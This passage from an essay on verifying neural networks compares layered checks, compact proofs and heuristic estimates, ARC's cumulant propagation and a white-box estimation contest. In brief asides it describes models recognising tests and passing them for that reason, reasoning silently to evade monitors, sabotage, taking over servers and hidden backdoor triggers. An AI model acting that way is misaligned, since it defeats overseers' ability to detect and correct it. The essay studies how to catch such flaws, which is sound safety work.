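The usual response is to use several checks, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that "we need a portfolio of different things", each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe.

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of flaws. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

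The first check misses 20% of flaws. If the checks are independent, the second misses 20% of those, so 4% of flaws get past both. If the second misses every flaw the first misses, 20% get past both, the same as with one check.

The table also shows the chance that a model contains a flaw after two clean results, assuming that the chance was 10% beforehand and that neither check raises false alarms.

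| How the misses are related | Second check misses what the first missed | Flaws out of 100 that pass both | Chance of a flaw after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Partly overlapping | 50% | 10 | 1.1% |
| Coinciding | 100% | 20 | 2.2% |

After one clean result the chance would already be 2.2%, and a second check with the same blind spots wouldn't lower it. An inspector who knows both miss rates but not how the misses are related can only promise that the two checks together miss at most 20%, which a single check already gave, and an inspector who doesn't know the miss rates can't promise anything.

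Adding checks helps only if they miss different flaws. Five independent checks that each miss 20% of flaws would together miss about 0.03%. But suppose 5% of flaws are invisible to all five, and the checks are independent on the rest. Each check could still miss 20% of flaws overall, but the five together would miss just over 5%, and adding more checks of the same kind would not bring that below 5%.

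Shared blind spots are a danger when testing language models. A model that recognizes tests can pass every behavioral test for that reason, and a model that reasons without writing anything down evades every monitor that reads its text. This is probably the best argument for looking inside models, even incompletely. Nanda and colleagues count "decorrelated evidence" among the strengths of interpretability, meaning evidence that is likely to go wrong in different ways from evidence from other methods. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports them, since the steering vector exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed.

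It is one case, though, and Nanda and colleagues don't estimate how often different methods miss the same flaw. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in models and counting how many get past all the checks, so they wouldn't need to assume that the checks fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% get past, they would need to plant 74 flaws and have at least one check catch each. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

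### Failures that happen only once

Inspecting without a guarantee works best when people can learn from what they missed. A flaw gets through, somebody notices the damage, and the next inspection includes a check for it. People who want a guarantee can reply that this process fails in the cases that worry them most, because there might be no next inspection if an AI system took control of its own servers or helped start a pandemic.

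Such failures are also hard to test for. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Testers can't safely put a model in such a situation, so they have to imitate one. A model that can tell the imitation from the real thing may behave differently in each, as Sonnet 4.5 did on its alignment tests. The miss rate that testers measure on failures they can safely produce may therefore be far lower than the miss rate on dangerous ones.

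This reply identifies a real gap but doesn't supply a guarantee. No method described so far can bound the chance of such a failure in a large language model. Until one can, a developer can rely on imperfect checks or keep the model out of situations where a single failure would be irreversible. The second option doesn't require understanding the network, but it means giving up some of what the model could do.

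Nanda hopes that if people can be fairly confident that today's systems aren't sabotaging them, they can use those systems to become even more confident in the next generation, but immediately adds "or maybe not". An older model that helps inspect its successor is another imperfect check, and if the two models come from similar training, they may well share blind spots.

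## Whether the unexplained remainder must be bounded or may be estimated

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations can start from the same understanding of a network and still give very different answers. A proof must bound the worst effect the remainder could have, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes that the remainder has no structure that matters and estimates its typical effect. The two answers are usually close for one small error. They differ more when many small errors pass through several parts of a network, because a proof must then allow for the errors combining in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

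### A remainder made of four matrices

The attention table in the Max-of-K networks shows how this happens. Each row holds the scores the head gives every token when a particular token comes last, and a number's score rises by about 7 with each step up in size.

The table is the product of four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues subtract the one or two strongest patterns from each matrix, leaving what looks like random noise. Multiplying the four leftovers gives the remainder of the table. The largest difference between two entries in the same row of the remainder is the most it can favor one token over another. In the network they studied most closely, this difference is 1.85, or about a quarter of a step, which is normally far too little to make the head prefer a smaller number to a larger one.

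Finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices. The shortest proof one could hope for would do little more than read each weight once, so it has to bound the product without computing it. For two matrices A and B, the difference between entries i and j in row r of the product satisfies

Σₖ A(r,k) × [B(k,i) − B(k,j)] ≤ Σₖ |A(r,k)| × (largest difference within row k of B)

The right side can be larger than the left because it uses the worst two columns for each k separately and makes every term positive, while the left side uses the same columns i and j in every term and lets positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose the row of A is (1, 1) and the rows of B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product is (0, 0), so the true difference is 0, but the bound is 2 + 2 = 4.

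Multiplying four matrices together takes three multiplications, and this bound can replace each of them. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares the exact answer with the bounds obtained by replacing one multiplication and all three. The last three rows of the table below are alternatives from Gross's *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any list of numbers, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

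| Method | Largest difference in a row | In steps of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two, then bound the last join | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound all three joins | 97 | 14 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

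With a bound of 5.67, the proof can still rely on the head to prefer the larger of two neighboring numbers, but with a bound of 97 it must allow for a head that prefers 37 to 50. When Gross and colleagues replaced the bound at one join with the bound at all three, and changed nothing else in the proof, the accuracy they could prove for the same network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

### Why the gap grows with depth

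Going from 1.85 to 97 multiplies the error by about 52 over three joins, or about 3.7 per join. We should expect a loss of roughly this size. A sum of n random terms, each +1 or −1, typically has size √n but can be as large as n. Each join in a product of noisy matrices is a sum of this kind, so assuming the worst case there makes the result larger by a factor of around √n, where n is the width of the matrices. Here n is 32, so √n is about 5.7.

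These factors multiply, so the gap between the real error and the proved bound grows exponentially with the number of joins. In a network of width 4,096, √n is 64, and ten joins in a row could inflate the bound by a factor of 64^10, or about 10^18.

Filan objected to Gross that multiplying out a few matrices takes little compute compared with running a network on every input. Gross agreed, and thought this would hold even for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nonlinear steps such as ReLU make the problem harder. Two matrices with a ReLU between them can't be multiplied into one, because the result depends on which neurons are active. A proof would have to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons, which is not much better than running every input. In a deep network, a proof therefore has to accept a looser bound at many of these steps or include a reason why the errors cancel. Gross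 and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could follow.

### ARC's argument for estimating

ARC concluded in 2024 that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behavior in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound.

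More generally, it is hard to prove that structure is absent. Besides the digits of pi, ARC's examples include the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. ARC considered a proof out of reach. ARC also gives an example from physics, the spread of a gas through a room. In all these cases, an informal argument from probability gives a convincing answer. ARC would accept the same kind of argument about the noise in a network.

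*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) is ARC's test of this idea on a Max-of-K network, which finds the largest of ten numbers. For each possible answer, the method computes the distribution of the head's attention scores almost exactly. It then assumes independence in several places where this is not quite true. For example, it treats the attention a token receives as unrelated to what the head copies from it, although both depend on which number the token is. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the values, and the whole calculation takes about three seconds.

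The table compares this estimate with the proofs of Gross and colleagues for networks that also take ten numbers.

| Method | Result | True value | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | At least 91.4% | 99.88% | 8.5 too low |
| Sub-cubic proof | At least 67.4% | 99.88% | 32.5 too low |
| Proof with attention matrices not multiplied out | At least 39.2% | 99.88% | 60.7 too low |
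| Heuristic estimate | 99.992% | 99.990% | 0.002 too high |
| Heuristic estimate, after adding noise to the weights | Varies | Varies | 2.5 too high on average |

Wu's estimate is thousands of times closer to the truth than the best of the short proofs, but the comparison is not exact. The proofs concern accuracy averaged over 151 networks, while Wu estimates the average probability that one network assigns to the right answer when all ten numbers are different.

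This is less of a success than it looks, for three reasons. One is that Wu's method multiplies out the matrices, as the cubic proof does, so the problem that turned 1.85 into 97 never arises.

The estimates of accuracy also tend to be too high. The estimate implies that the network gives about 8 parts in 100,000 of its probability to wrong answers, but the true figure is about 10. After Wu added random noise to every weight, the estimates were again too high on average. The coarse way of storing distributions may explain part of this, because using more than ten averages lowers the estimates. An estimate of accuracy that is 2.5 points too high could lead to the release of a network that should have failed, whereas an inspector can safely rely on a proved lower bound that is 8.5 points too low.

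Third, a good estimate may still be a poor explanation by ARC's own standard. Wu had not done the surprise accounting for this estimate, but strongly suspected that the total would exceed the limit set by the network's size.

### When the noise is not random

The case for estimating is strongest if the remainder is noise. Gross and colleagues tested this on the four leftover matrices by replacing their entries with random numbers drawn from the same distribution. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. If the results follow a normal distribution, a value that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 trials.

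The leftovers therefore contain some structure, even though each matrix looks random alone. The errors tend to be larger in the part of the table for large numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest number in a random sequence is high, it usually exceeds the second largest by more, so noise does less harm there and training puts less pressure on the model to remove it.

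An estimate based on random noise would have been about 30% too low. That is much closer to the true value than the bounds of 5.67 and 97, and the error makes no practical difference in this network, because 1.31 and 1.85 are both small compared with a step of 7. But the error is again on the unsafe side, and nobody would have known that without multiplying out the matrices.

Early tests by the same group on modular addition are more worrying for the heuristic view. A shorter proof usually treats more of the network as noise. If that part were noise, replacing it with random numbers should do little damage, however short the proof. In these tests, the results instead got steeply worse as the proofs got shorter, much as the proved bounds do. The group concluded that only a narrow range of explanations leaves the rest of the network truly structureless yet impossible to prove harmless. Estimating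 would have its clearest advantage over proving in that range.

The group called this evidence very preliminary, and it comes from toy networks, so it is weak. But it is consistent with results from causal scrubbing, a test that replaces everything that is irrelevant according to an explanation with activations from other inputs. Filan remarked to Gross that explanations put through this test held up less well than people had thought. Much of what researchers call noise is probably structure they haven't found.

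ARC can reply that a gap of four standard deviations is a useful signal, because someone who finds the structure behind it can correct the estimate. But then a good estimate requires much of the same understanding as a good proof. Someone still has to find the structure that exists, although they don't have to prove that there is no more of it.

ARC acknowledges that that search could fail if someone had used cryptography to scramble the weights. A proof about such a network would still be valid, though its bound would probably be vacuous, whereas an estimate could be badly wrong with no sign of the error.

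### Proving what is understood and sampling the rest

Gross told Filan that he thinks researchers could prove what they can about the structured parts and use estimates or sampling for the parts that look random. He described this as his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. Gross and colleagues also suggest that future work move from worst-case to typical-case guarantees.

Filan proposed a simple version in which an inspector picks entries of the product at random, computes only those, and checks that they are small. The randomness comes from the inspector's choice of entries, not from the weights, so the method would work even if an adversary had set the weights. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to try it, but he pointed out that several paths through a network can share the same matrices, so it isn't obvious how to combine the samples from different paths.

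The attention table has 4,096 entries. If an inspector samples 300 at random and finds that all are small, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the table's entries are large, which still allows for about 41 large entries. This may be good enough for a claim about average accuracy, but it would not support a claim that the head never attends to the wrong token, because one large entry could make that claim false.

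### Removing the remainder

Researchers on the proof side mostly favor remedies that change the network. Gross hopes to train away noise that serves no purpose and to arrange the rest by a rule. In a Max-of-K network, a developer could go further and delete the unexplained remainder of the attention table, which Gross believes slightly improves performance. The new network's table would have no remainder to bound.

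A developer could also replace the remainder with numbers drawn at random. These numbers would be independent by construction, so the developer could use probability theory to bound the remainder's effect with high confidence. This works only if the network still performs well afterwards, and the tests on modular addition suggest it often won't when the explanation is crude.

Another option is a design in which fewer parts interact. Gross gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with between 600 and 700 billion weights that uses only about 40 billion of them on any one token. He expects a proof about it to be about as long as one for an ordinary model with 40 billion weights. That would be much shorter than a proof for an ordinary model of DeepSeek-V3's full size, but errors could still compound as they passed through every layer.

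Gross doesn't expect proofs about large models, as companies release them, to be any more compact than merging a few nearly identical inputs would make them. He thinks compact proofs are more likely when the stakes are so high that a developer is willing to change the model to suit the proof. An inspector who can't change the network must realistically choose between a vacuous bound and an estimate.

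### What automated proof writing changes

Gross told Filan in early 2025 that he thought AI models could already write the long, tedious proofs that software verification requires. Such a proof typically has 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program it covers, so verifying Linux's 30 million lines could take up to three billion lines of proof. He saw the remaining problems as engineering problems, including the speed of the programs that check proofs. In his doctoral work, he had calculated that one such check would take more than 4,000 millennia.

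Gross also pointed to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs millions of lines long.

Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in compact proofs for small networks goes into error terms. AI could now do much of that work, turn arguments that exist only on paper into machine-checked ones, and handle details such as rounding.

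But changing who writes the proof does not tighten the bound. The figure of 97 is the correct result of applying a valid formula to the weights. A machine-checked proof that the remainder is at most 97 would be more trustworthy than one on paper, but the bound would be no closer to 1.85. Tightening it without more computation requires finding a reason why the errors cancel in this particular network.

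AI could help look for that reason, and a very long search is acceptable if it ends in a short argument. Better mathematics might also help. Gross and colleagues got the bound of 2,732 by using the Frobenius norm to limit a matrix's largest singular value. They know of no better limit that is always quicker to verify than computing the singular values in full. Gross also told Filan that quickly checking whether many random vectors are nearly perpendicular would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

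It is sometimes possible to prove that structure is absent. ARC gives an example from number theory, in which each whole number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Mathematicians have used fairly advanced techniques to prove that the two values balance out in the long run, as coin flips would.

Mathematicians have proved that products of random matrices stay small with high probability. To apply this result to a network's remainder, an inspector would have to show that the numbers in the trained network behave like random ones, and in the Max-of-K network they don't quite. Every newly trained network also has a new remainder, so a proof about one does not automatically carry over to the next.

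Automated proof writing may be more useful for ordinary software than for neural networks. Gross recommends that people who need guarantees in critical systems have an AI write a conventional program and prove things about that program, which is smaller and more predictable than the network that wrote it. Filan objects that airlines still employ pilots, partly because nobody has written software that handles takeoff and landing as well as they do. If a task is too messy for conventional code, the network has to do it, and the inspector still has to account for the network's unexplained remainder.

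## Whether estimates from the weights keep up with sampling as networks grow

A bound of 97 is clearly loose when the true value is 1.85. An estimate is harder to judge, because you can't tell whether it is good from the number alone. ARC designed surprise accounting to distinguish good estimates from bad ones, but nobody has convincingly applied it to a network with more than a few dozen weights. In 2025 ARC adopted a test that is easier to run, in which an explanation of a network should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

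The average can also be the probability of a catastrophic output, if a program C reads the network's output and returns 1 when it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC hopes to estimate this probability faster than sampling can by using the structure of both the network and C.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

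10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to produce one catastrophe. Someone who knows that C has this structure can estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately, which ARC says would take about 3 million runs in total. That many runs would produce only about one hit per condition, so the estimate would be rough. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about 100 million runs per condition, still far fewer than 10^18.

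The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose a shared mechanism sets off all three on one input in a billion. The true probability is then about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would hardly reveal this, because the shared mechanism accounts for only a thousandth of the cases in which that condition holds.

### The matching sampling principle

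ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. Write M for an architecture (a network's design without its weights), θ for the weights, and M_θ(c, x) for the output. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, both random strings of bits. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an advice string π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ's length, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

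1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the error of sampling. The expected squared error of an average over N runs is the variance of the output divided by N, and here N is 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. For an output that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so G's typical error can be at most 0.005.

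The advice string π is the explanation. The context c prevents cheating, because without it π could contain the average output and G could copy it. A 100-bit context allows about 10^30 different averages, far too many to list in π, so G has to work them out. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over random contexts, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and no estimator could be expected to handle the worst possible program without advice about it.

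Nobody has formally defined the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator draws no random samples, though it may run the network on inputs it has a reason to choose. Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third. Researchers can still test particular algorithms, since it is usually obvious whether an algorithm draws samples.

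ARC supports the principle with the example of a logic circuit that takes 100 bits. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. With so many possible inputs, a gap this large must have a cause, which π can describe. For example, some gates might share inputs. A simple calculation gives 1/16 for (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) because it treats the four inputs as independent, but x₂ appears twice, so the right answer is 1/8.

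Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π needs to record only that those ten bits matter, and G can run all 1,024 cases. If G has time for just 512, it can assume that half of the rest output 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that G match sampling, not that it beat sampling.

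G doesn't check whether the advice π is true. ARC accepts this because it wants another program to write π while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training. The accuracy guarantee would then hold on average over training runs. But an outside inspector would have to trust whoever supplied π.

Matching sampling is also a weak standard for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), while the answer "0" has a squared error of p². The answer "0" therefore meets the second condition whenever p is below about ε², or one divided by the number of runs. For the network that fails on a single 40-bit string, an estimator given as much time as a million runs could miss the failure and still match sampling, because sampling would miss it too. Only a method that beats sampling can provide useful information about such failures. ARC expects that an estimator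 able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, including trained networks, but this is a hope and not part of the principle.

### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation is the estimator that ARC has developed furthest. It starts with statistics that describe the whole input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

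These statistics are called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and their covariances, which measure how much two neurons rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure departures from it. A neuron's own third-order cumulant, for example, measures how lopsided its values are.

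Suppose each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and then applies ReLU, and the network's inputs come from a standard normal distribution.

1. Start with the inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. Means μ become Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each order.
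3. Apply ReLU. Treat each neuron's value as roughly normal and use the known formulas for what ReLU does to a normal distribution. A neuron with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Two such neurons with a covariance of 0.1 come out with a covariance of about 0.025.
4. Repeat for every layer, then read off the means at the output.

Only the third step is approximate. In the example, the exact covariance for normal inputs is 0.0258, and the simplest formula omits the last 0.0008. ReLU's output also isn't normal, since it is never negative. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so the total is nearly normal again, and closer to normal in a wider network. Some lopsidedness remains, and the more accurate versions correct for it by also tracking third- or fourth-order cumulants.

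The computation required grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,500 entries in its covariance matrix and 16.8 million third-order entries. ARC's method stores the highest order in a compressed form, which reduces the computation by a factor roughly equal to the width when that order is three or higher.

The method tracks orders up to K and treats nearly everything above K as zero. This applies the presumption of independence to groups of neurons.

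### Results on random networks

In May 2026 ARC's researchers reported tests of the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They used multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, widths of 4 to 256 neurons and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sampled inputs out evenly, made sampling only 1 to 10 times better. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, ARC's current code does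 less well because minor operations take up most of that time.

The researchers also proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers and random weights, as the width n grows. The basic method reaches an average squared error proportional to ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², which is as good as sampling. The compressed version takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

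Both theorems assume a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers expect to extend them. A more basic limitation is that the theorems concern only the average error over random weights, while an inspector would need a limit on the error for one particular network.

The rare-event results are the most relevant to safety. The researchers changed the last layer so that each neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes each neuron's average output a small probability. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and gave the estimator as much computation as 5,695 samples would require.

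With that many samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% down to about 1 in 570,000, a probability a hundred times lower. Sampling would need around 6 million runs to match that accuracy there, or about 1,100 times the computation. Cumulant propagation beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

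This is an advantage over sampling where sampling is weakest, but the event is easy to extrapolate to. A neuron in a random network exceeds 3 when many small contributions add up, so its values roughly follow a bell curve, and the method only has to get the curve's tail right. A network trained to fail on one particular string has no such tail to extrapolate from.

### How width helps and depth hurts

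ARC conjectures that for a network with L hidden layers and width n, the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

c × (L/n)^K

where c depends only on K. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error of a third-order method by eight, while doubling the width would divide it by eight. The measurements roughly fit this formula in deep networks. Sampling's error, by the same measure, does not grow with depth at all. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

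The worst-case bounds on the Max-of-K attention table loosen with width, and exponentially with the number of joins. Estimates of random networks get more accurate with width, and their errors appear to grow only as a power of the depth. If trained networks behaved like random ones, this would be a strong reason to prefer estimates for large networks.

### A contest in which sampling won

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd ranks entries by squared error, adjusted in favor of those that use less than the full computing budget. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote at the launch that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

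The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each, and a budget of about 65,000 ordinary runs per network. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collected results from the entrants' own write-ups. The most successful published approach was structured sampling, which replaces random inputs with a carefully spaced set. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles the output, so only the direction of the input matters. Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, consisting of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. One entrant proved that, for an idealized network of infinite width, no other fixed set of that size with nonnegative weights could reduce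 the expected squared error by more than about 0.02%.

The table shows the squared error that entrants reported on the contest's public networks, except for the last row, which comes from an experiment by keenanpepper. "Analytic" means the method uses no sampling.

| Method | Squared error (× 10^−7) |
|---|---|
| Structured sampling with corrections (Team Puffi) | 1.9 |
| Ordinary sampling (the grader's own reference) | 6.5 |
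| Analytic (Team Puffi) | 26.6 |
| Analytic, with formulas learned by training (keenanpepper) | 150 |
| The same approach, with exact means and covariances supplied at every layer | 8.1 |

In a direct comparison on 30 new networks, Team Puffi's analytic estimator had 7.94 times the error of structured sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a switch from an analytic estimator to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

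keenanpepper, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, describes training an analytic estimator on half a million random networks. The last row of the table suggests what went wrong. Given the exact means and covariances at each layer, the approach came close to ordinary sampling while using much less computation. The estimator just couldn't keep its own statistics accurate over 32 layers. Another entrant measured how such errors build up and found that 95% of the error at each layer was error passed on from the layer before.

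The better sampling methods also used the weights, which let them skip neurons that never fire, and Team Puffi reduced its sampling error by 17.6% by calculating the first few layers analytically. The table may be missing the best approach. After AIcrowd removed two suspicious scores, the leading public entry had an error of 0.36 on the same scale, about a fifth of the error from structured sampling. As of mid-August, its author had not explained how it worked.

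### Where the advantage changes hands

keenanpepper asked whether width or depth had decided the result. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311, ran the comparison and posted the following table in reply to keenanpepper. Each entry is the typical squared error of a simple analytic method divided by that of ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. The analytic method wins where the ratio is below 1.

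| Layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

Which method does better depends on both width and depth. At width 64, sampling overtakes the analytic method somewhere between 16 and 24 layers, while at width 1,024 the analytic method is still ahead at 48 layers. The results vary a lot from network to network, so small differences between entries mean little.

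At the contest's own size, 256 by 32, the ratio is 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38. Sampling clearly won the contest despite this tie, partly because the contest allowed far more computation. The analytic method in the table tracks only means and covariances, which at width 256 takes about as much computation as 512 runs, while the contest allowed about 65,000. Extra runs directly improve a sampler's accuracy, but an analytic method has to track third-order cumulants to improve, and keenanpepper found that computing those exactly would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the contest's entire computation budget. The contest's leading samplers were also far better than ordinary sampling.

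### Wider and shallower networks

For the second phase, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget again equaled about 65,000 ordinary runs. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

The change had the intended effect on the public leaderboard. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a third-order estimator that ranked about tenth in September, with a squared error of 0.21 × 10^−7 using a quarter of the budget. 504aldo measured this score as about 200 times better than that of pure sampling. The leaders had slightly lower errors and used less of the budget, but 504aldo didn't know how their methods worked. These are an entrant's figures from before the contest closed, and the prizes depend on a final run on unseen networks.

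ARC's formula would predict this reversal. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which should reduce the error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500. The error of 504aldo's estimator is about 1/125 that of Team Puffi's analytic estimator from the first phase. The estimators differ in several ways, so this comparison is only a rough check.

ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size, and much of 504aldo's work went into making it more efficient. ReLU creates new departures from a normal distribution in every layer, and the estimator carries each layer's contribution forward separately. Leaving out even one of these contributions roughly quadrupled the final error. An inspector who saw one in an early layer might well have dismissed it as noise.

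The estimator also uses a few constants that 504aldo fitted to eight of the public networks, so it doesn't deduce everything from the weights. ARC wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on such constants or on sampling. Progress was still fast, and the final score was more than 70 times better than that of the covariance method supplied as an example. 504aldo directed the work, and Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code. ARC held the contest partly to see how far AI models could push a problem with a clear numerical score.

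### From random weights to trained ones

All the networks in the paper and the contest have random weights, so there is no learned structure to put in the advice string π. ARC is betting that it can first solve random networks and then work out how to adapt the methods at each step of training. ARC says even the first part is unfinished, because its methods break down as networks get deeper.

Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Let A and B be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let C be their product. Every pair of the three is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would treat them as independent, even though A × B × C is always 1. Large relationships among many neurons are unlikely in a random network, but a trained network may depend on them.

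How much this matters for a hidden trigger depends on how the network detects it. Suppose that a single neuron counts how many of 40 input bits match the trigger and computes

ReLU(matches − 39)

The neuron outputs 1 on the trigger and 0 on every other input. For random inputs, the number of bits that match the trigger has mean 20 and variance 10. Treating that number as normal gives an average output of about one in 2 billion. The true value is one in 1.1 trillion, so the estimate is about 500 times too high. It still shows that the neuron can fire, which a million random samples almost certainly would not. If the network instead scrambled the bits through several layers before checking them, the relationships that reveal the trigger could involve dozens of neurons at once. A method that tracks cumulants only up to third or fourth order would set those relationships to zero.

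ARC's main progress on trained networks concerns a narrow case with two layers of weights. The first layer is random and feeds a very wide hidden layer, and training changes only the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, since training could make the high-order cumulants the largest. Instead, ARC approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs and stores the polynomial's coefficients in π. The hidden layer is wide enough for π to hold all the coefficients needed, and ARC believes a program could learn them while the network trains.

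The remaining task is to turn these coefficients into an average output, which requires approximating an infinite sum. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. For layers that are large but not that wide, ARC was still looking for a faster method in late 2025. It was also unsure whether the finished algorithm would be quicker than sampling in practice. ARC has challenged others to match sampling on the much smaller trained network with 432 weights, and that challenge is still open.

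*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports a small experiment on weights that stop being random as the network trains. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, measuring its error with cumulant propagation instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. The researchers suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once training has begun.

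They nevertheless conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating an average if it has access to the network's training history. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and the evidence for it so far comes almost entirely from random networks and similar random problems.

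Cumulant propagation would also have to handle realistic inputs. It starts from exact statistics of the input distribution, which are easy to write down for normally distributed noise but not for the text that people send to a language model. ARC suggests putting a generative model in front of the network to turn random noise into realistic inputs. The estimate would then describe the network's behavior only on the kinds of input that the generator produces.

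## Whether a guarantee about stated behavior reaches unknown flaws

Proofs, estimates and circuit tests all begin with someone stating a behavior and a set of inputs, so it isn't obvious that any of them can cover a flaw nobody has thought of.

A guarantee about stated behavior can cover flaws whose causes are unknown, such as a trigger string or a mechanism spread over several layers. It covers harms that nobody has thought of only if the statement is broad enough to include them.

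### Why Max-of-K is a favorable case

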